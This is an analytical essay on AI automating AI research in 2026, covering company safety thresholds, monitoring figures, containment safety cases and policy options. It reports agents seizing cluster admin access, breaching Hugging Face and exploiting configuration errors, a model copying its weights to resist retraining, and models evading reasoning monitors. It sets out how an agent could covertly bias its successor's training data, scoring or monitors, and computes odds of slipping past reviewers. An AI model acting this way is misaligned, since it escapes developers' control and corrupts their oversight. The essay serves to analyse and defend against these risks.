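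Anthropic has since changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a 10 November filing in which the company says it has met its own threshold for a doubling, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The filing is largely a forecast, because the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

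How much to trust these findings is a matter of judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That reason is fair, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. METR's report is still much better evidence than a company's account of itself, but for now readers have to trust METR on the most important parts.

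### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, the process might keep accelerating. This is I. J. Good's old argument applied to a company that uses its models for research. Whether the acceleration continues depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, which Bostrom called recalcitrance.

Forethought, a research group, has studied whether this could happen through better software alone, with no additional chips. Its analysis uses a quantity r, which can be understood as the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of all the research effort so far. Suppose AI does all the research, so that better software means proportionally more research effort per month. Each doubling of quality then takes

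2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go as follows.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

Progress speeds up when r is above 1, until something outside the formula stops it, but slows down when r is below 1, even if AI does all the research. A two-fold acceleration today therefore doesn't show whether the feedback will sustain itself, because it could be a one-time increase to a faster but steady pace.

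The table also applies only if people do none of the work. If a tenth of it still needs a person working at the old speed, the overall pace can't exceed ten times the original, however good the models become. McCandlish says METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and METR was told that most of the current gain comes from AI assisting people rather than working autonomously.

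Chips may be the other limit. In August, new security restrictions forced OpenAI to cut the computing power for training experiments on Astra-class models by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models and used about 85% of the freed computing power. They evidently had more experiments in mind than chips to run them on. In that situation, faster researchers mostly add to the experiments waiting to run, though better judgement about which ones to run would still help.

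METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no significant ones that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It says its view changed several times as it received more information, and this is one of the subjects that Anthropic redacted heavily.

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a forum post, argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise them. It says automated researchers couldn't invent the missing data, partly because they couldn't judge success at tasks they did not yet understand. This argument may underrate how far skill in one field carries over to another. But METR's doubling applies only to well-specified tasks whose answers a program can check, and automated research would probably do best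 on those tasks.

### What the sceptics can claim

This case supports the redundancy objection better than any other. Agents now play a large part in improving AI because the companies that build them assign them the work. The agents don't need to want more capability, and the companies supply the chips, data and access.

When a developer makes progress faster, an agent also gains less of a lead by improving itself. By the earlier estimate, an improvement equivalent to five times as much training compute matched about seven months of ordinary progress. If progress is now twice as fast, the developer would match the same improvement in about three and a half months. An agent that spends a week building itself better tools would keep its advantage for less time, because the company will replace its model sooner than before.

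Anthropic may reach Bostrom's crossover, where AI does most of the work of improving AI, solely by instructing its AI systems to do that work. Anyone worried about this should look mainly at what the company decides to build and how quickly, as the sceptics have been recommending.

### Influence over the next model

The reply is that this arrangement gives an agent a much better opportunity than a stolen password does. In the notation used earlier, an agent that gathers resources for itself adds *a* to what it has, and usually loses it when the run ends. An agent that helps train its successor can affect *w′*, the new weights. Any change it made to them would be present in every copy the company then ran, and perhaps in the models those copies helped build.

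An agent with aims of its own could try to influence what the next model values in several ways. It could slip unsuitable examples into the training data, or write a scoring program that rewards slightly the wrong thing. It could also leave a gap in the software that monitors other agents, or describe experimental results so that people choose the design it prefers. It could do all of this within its assigned work, without breaking into any system. The redundancy objection does not apply here, because no developer is trying to give its agents a say in what the next model will value. Although the company ordered the research, the hidden change would be agent-driven growth, or at least agent-driven influence if it served the agent's aims without making the new model more capable.

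Evidence supports parts of this argument. Agents have the opportunity, since they write most of Anthropic's code and people struggle to keep up with reviewing it. Agents have also gained access they weren't meant to have, as when some of OpenAI's took administrator control of a research cluster in July. Agents' unauthorised behaviour has probably already affected later weights, since OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded it. Nothing suggests that those agents meant to change their successors, though.

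The deliberate version, in which a model secretly shapes another model, is conjecture. It requires an agent with a lasting goal that concerns future models, and when Anthropic investigated its agents' break-ins, it found no goals beyond the assigned task. The nearest evidence is an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents about a plan to retrain it, often tried to copy its weights elsewhere. The setting was contrived, and the model was resisting a change to itself rather than trying to shape another model.

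An agent trying to pass its goals on to a successor would also have to know how, and would run into the alignment problem that Salib describes. Weakening a safety test is easier because the agent could do it without knowing how to pass on any of its goals. The more plausible danger for now is therefore a successor with worse safeguards, whatever its goals turn out to be.

Agents that make hidden changes also risk discovery. Suppose reviewers have only a 10% chance of catching each hidden change. An agent that needs ten changes to achieve its purpose would get them all through about 35% of the time. If 20 agents each tried a single change, the company would catch at least one of them 88% of the time and could start to investigate. On average, though, 18 of the 20 changes would get through, and someone would have to find them. These odds favour a company that takes the first discovery seriously,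 but OpenAI's staff saw the message board in June and let the test continue.

According to Anthropic's published monitoring figures, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any moment in August. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions made that month. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people saw about 50 of them.

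These numbers are hard to interpret. A blocked action may have been an honest mistake or a false alarm, and a low rate of blocking could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things. It would help to know how often the monitor catches changes planted on purpose. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track whether their ability to oversee the research keeps pace with its speed, and note that the usual capability benchmarks can't measure this.

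OpenAI argues that an automated researcher can also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous agents. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research overall, and about 12% of its computing power for AI-driven research. Safety research often needs less computing power than training does, so these low shares don't prove neglect. But if the same models build and check their successor, a fault they share could go undetected at both stages.

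At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wants to let people study a new model before it helps build another. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic follows the rule. The rule also exempts work on safety, security and alignment, so a flawed new model could spend its first two weeks working on the safeguards meant to detect its flaws.

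## What company safety rules treat as the danger

Anthropic's 14-day wait adds to the written rules that it and its rivals have been revising since 2023. Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, publish a safety policy with *thresholds*. A threshold is an ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Once a model has that ability, the policy requires the company to add safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these policies share, including conditions for halting development and an intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate their abilities.

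The thresholds are evidence of which kind of growth the companies feared, because each company had to choose what to guard against. But a company is also constrained by its own thresholds, so it may prefer ones it doesn't expect to reach soon.

### From replication to automated research

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, treated autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as a trigger for stronger safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, says that Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

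In October 2024, Anthropic demoted ARA to a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would no longer have to apply them automatically. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the reasons. Anthropic had chosen ARA partly to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It now thought that ARA, at the level it had first considered, didn't require the stronger safeguards. In the same revision, it added a threshold for systems that could significantly advance AI development, because such progress might happen faster than the company could evaluate the risks.

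OpenAI made much the same choice. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, released in December 2023, put replication and self-improvement together in a category called model autonomy. The second version (2025) separated them. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, with thresholds and required safeguards. Replication became a Research Category, for which OpenAI said it was still developing tests and accounts of how the harm would happen. The company accepted that replication could pose a risk of severe harm but said it did not yet meet the criteria for tracking, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo.

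People interpreted this change in opposite ways. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the framework for putting more emphasis on replication, which now had its own heading. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, argued that a company is bound to fail if it defends only against moves it can describe in detail, above all with replication. The breach of Hugging Face partly supports his general point, since OpenAI's agents got out by routes the company hadn't known about. But those agents never ran copies of themselves on the machines they took over, so the breach is weak evidence that OpenAI should have tracked replication.

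Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* changed in the same direction. The first version, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to keep copies of itself running on rented hardware. By February 2025, the company had dropped this threshold, kept its thresholds for machine learning research, and added levels for "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that the company can't rule out its undermining human control.

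| Policy | Replication | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Triggers stronger safeguards | No threshold |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Checkpoint for more testing | Threshold |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No threshold | Threshold |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Part of "model autonomy" | Part of "model autonomy" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Research Category | Tracked Category |
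| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Threshold | Threshold |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No threshold | Threshold |

METR, whose researchers had devised the early tests for ARA, also decided in 2024 to give a replication threshold lower priority, though it still treated rogue replication as a distinct threat. METR doesn't sell models, so it had no commercial reason to want the threshold gone.

Models were getting better at replication tests throughout this period, and a company that demotes a replication threshold as its models approach it deserves some suspicion. But the replacement threshold, for automating AI research, is hardly more convenient, because these companies are trying to automate AI research and expect to cross it. On balance, the companies seem to have made the change because they judge research automation to be the more serious danger, which supports the sceptics of agent-driven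 growth.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

In version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic said that automated AI research could by itself make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. It set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. This threshold has been hard to define, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI improves, not each researcher's output.

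Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, offers two ways to reach the threshold. One is for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" that plausibly comes in large part from automated research. In Anthropic's example, developers ordinarily use 3 times as much compute each year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives

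9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in a year.

The July revision also established that the threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose models improve by 10 points a year on some scale. Human researchers then start running out of ideas and would manage only 5 points on their own, but with AI they still reach 10. AI has doubled what the pace would otherwise have been, and by the measure used earlier for agents, its added contribution is large, at half of all progress. Anthropic chose to measure the total pace because it wants to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and a steady total gives less reason to expect the pace to keep rising.

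OpenAI sets two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model is High if it helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, measured against how those researchers worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can do AI research better than people can, or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's doubling threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's Critical level.

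In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model at the High level for self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi praises OpenAI for admitting this, but notes that the company's own report found the model evaded monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests. OpenAI relies on those monitors as one of its safeguards.

A threshold's practical effect depends on what the company must do after crossing it, and Anthropic has loosened its policy on this point. In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when the company has a clear lead or when every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. Anthropic says it may still pause at other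 times, but it doesn't have to.

The company that names automated research as a leading danger has also made its promise to stop conditional on what its rivals do. The argument about rivals is reasonable, and anyone who thinks the danger comes from developers should take it seriously. It implies that a rule binding only one company will do little, so the rule has to cover all of them. Anthropic similarly recommends that third parties, probably under national regulation, decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough. Anthropic reported in its November filing that it has reached the doubling, so the question is more than hypothetical.

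### The agent inside the company

Despite these changes, the companies still worry about what agents do on their own. Anthropic's version 3.0 has another threshold, for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately able to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. In the near term, Anthropic expects this to apply mostly inside AI companies, where a system might manipulate how its successors are trained or the evidence people use to judge their safety.

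Unlike most thresholds, this one depends on what a model has access to as well as what it can do. The same model could be below the threshold in a sealed laboratory and above it once a company lets it run the company's training jobs.

The concern is older than version 3.0. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of people its security had to stop from stealing model weights, partly because it said the danger from automated research generally comes from AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" rather than from theft. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but said this was becoming hard to establish with confidence. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

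The companies therefore gave less attention to an agent that escapes and supports itself, and more to one that stays where its developer put it and misuses its access. This supports the sceptics' view that a rogue agent would struggle to keep up with its developer, but not the broader claim that agents add little risk, because an agent that secretly influenced the next model would be acting on its own initiative.

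### How agents interrupted their developers in 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents slowed the developer's progress, contrary to the redundancy objection's premise that its pace doesn't depend on what agents do.

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored a limited route for running code and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) adds that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents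 hacked startup* that researchers would be unable to proceed until their runs met the new requirements.

OpenAI's second reason for these delays was that it couldn't rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that such a model could find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human help. Astra took no part in the breach, and its skill came from its developer. OpenAI was responding in August both to what some agents had done and to what a better model might be able to do.

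On 20 September, monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Anthropic also suspended some of its training environments after break-ins by its own models.

The extra monitoring may end up costing OpenAI more than the pauses did. The two dated pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and neither stopped all of its work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. If the chips for this work are fixed in number, the share left for the models themselves is

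1 / 1.2 ≈ 83%.

Losing the other 17% for a year is like stopping the monitored work for two months. The loss varies a great deal between runs, and OpenAI can buy more chips, but an agent's added contribution can evidently be negative for the developer. The company now accepts a continuing loss to prevent agents from regaining the access they had for a few days.

OpenAI also responded to the incidents by giving its agents less access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access because it doesn't think the current state of alignment, monitoring and internet security justifies allowing it. In training, at least, this is the opposite of what the redundancy objection assumes. But OpenAI still gives models internet access and the use of company systems once they pass a review and its employees start working with them, so sceptics can say it has only postponed the access.

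### Making the case that a model will stay contained

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. Much of the framework dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, OpenAI called for developers to write *safety cases* that cover containment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for systems such as nuclear plants and railways.

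A threshold marks when a model has become dangerous. A safety case for containment must show that a model can't access what its developer has withheld, even during training, so it is the first of these rules to directly address agent-driven growth during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and no longer relies on isolated environments alone. OpenAI puts models in sandboxes inside virtual machines, cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

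The difficult part of such an argument is showing that the barriers fail independently. Suppose an agent has to get through three barriers to escape, and each one fails for 1 agent in 100. If the failures are independent, 1 agent in a million escapes, and a run of 20,000 agents has about a 2% chance of at least one escape. If a single flaw opens two of the barriers at once, 1 agent in 10,000 escapes, and that chance rises to about 86%.

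The software store that OpenAI's agents used in July was a flaw of this kind, since it gave them a route to the internet and a way to talk to one another. OpenAI says it has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed its network so that compromising one component isn't enough to reach the internet. Its monitors can also halt a job, and EconoTimes reports that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of being instructed to. These are the company's own descriptions, and an agent that finds an unknown flaw could still make the estimate behind a safety case wrong.

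### How the European code counts tools and access

Companies can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code deals with resources more directly than the early company policies did. It names loss of control as one of four risks that providers of the most capable models must assess. It lists capabilities such as self-replication and automating AI research as sources of risk, and separately lists a model's affordances, which include its access to tools and computing power.

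OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet the code. The framework's risk tiers cover cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not self-improvement. The company's *Preparedness Framework* tracks self-improvement but has no category for loss of control. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that under the EU rules, OpenAI must revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. Connecting a model to a bank's payment system could therefore require a new assessment even if the model's weights stayed the same.

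This works for resources that somebody decides to supply, such as a new integration, but a company can't report in advance a password that its agent will find next month. To cover such cases, the assessment would have to consider what the model could plausibly obtain for itself, as Sharkey and colleagues proposed with their idea of reachable capabilities.

### What each side would limit

If developers are the main source of danger, training is the obvious thing to limit. Governments or companies could cap the largest runs, require a wait between model generations, or require an outsider to approve a safety case before each run. If agents gain much of their capability through their own actions, it makes more sense to limit what a running system can access. Developers would grant narrow permissions, isolate agents from the internet and from each other, and issue passwords that expire when the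 task ends. Companies that rent out computing power would check who their customers are, as banks do.

| Measure | What it would do about the events of 2026 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Slower or smaller training runs | Reduce the pace at Anthropic and OpenAI | Agents running on models that already exist |
| Isolation during training and testing | Close most of the routes that agents used in July | Influence over the next model by agents with permission to work on it |
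| Narrow, short-lived passwords | Make the credentials that agents found much less useful | Access gained through software flaws |
| Identity checks on buyers of computing power | Make it harder for a rogue agent to rent machines | Machines that it hacks |

Isolation and caps on new training cannot replace each other. A cap would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the models that carried it out had already been trained, and isolation would not have stopped Anthropic from doubling its pace, because its agents were using access the company wanted them to have.

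The sides disagree most about what should happen if containment works. Someone worried mainly about agents taking tools, accounts and authority for themselves might let a company train as fast as it likes behind good barriers. A sceptic would answer that the company plans to use the model outside those barriers. Once the model has passed a review, staff and customers will give it tools, accounts and authority, so a very capable model with bad aims wouldn't need to steal them. The sceptic seems right, at least about models that companies mean to release. Isolation gives protection during training and testing, and time to find out what a model is like, but it can't make the model safe to release.

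Still, both sides have reason to protect weights from theft and to monitor the agents that work inside AI companies. They should also want developers to test models with more resources than the developers plan to provide, because such tests better measure the model itself and what it could do with resources it took. OpenAI's August pause followed both sets of recommendations, since the company slowed its training to repair its isolation.

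Records of who is using large amounts of computing power would help address both sources of risk. A regulator could use them to check that a developer is keeping to a limit on training, and a seller could use them to notice that a customer renting 500 chips has no verifiable owner. The records would be less reliable for catching a rogue agent, because it could rent a few chips from each of many sellers.
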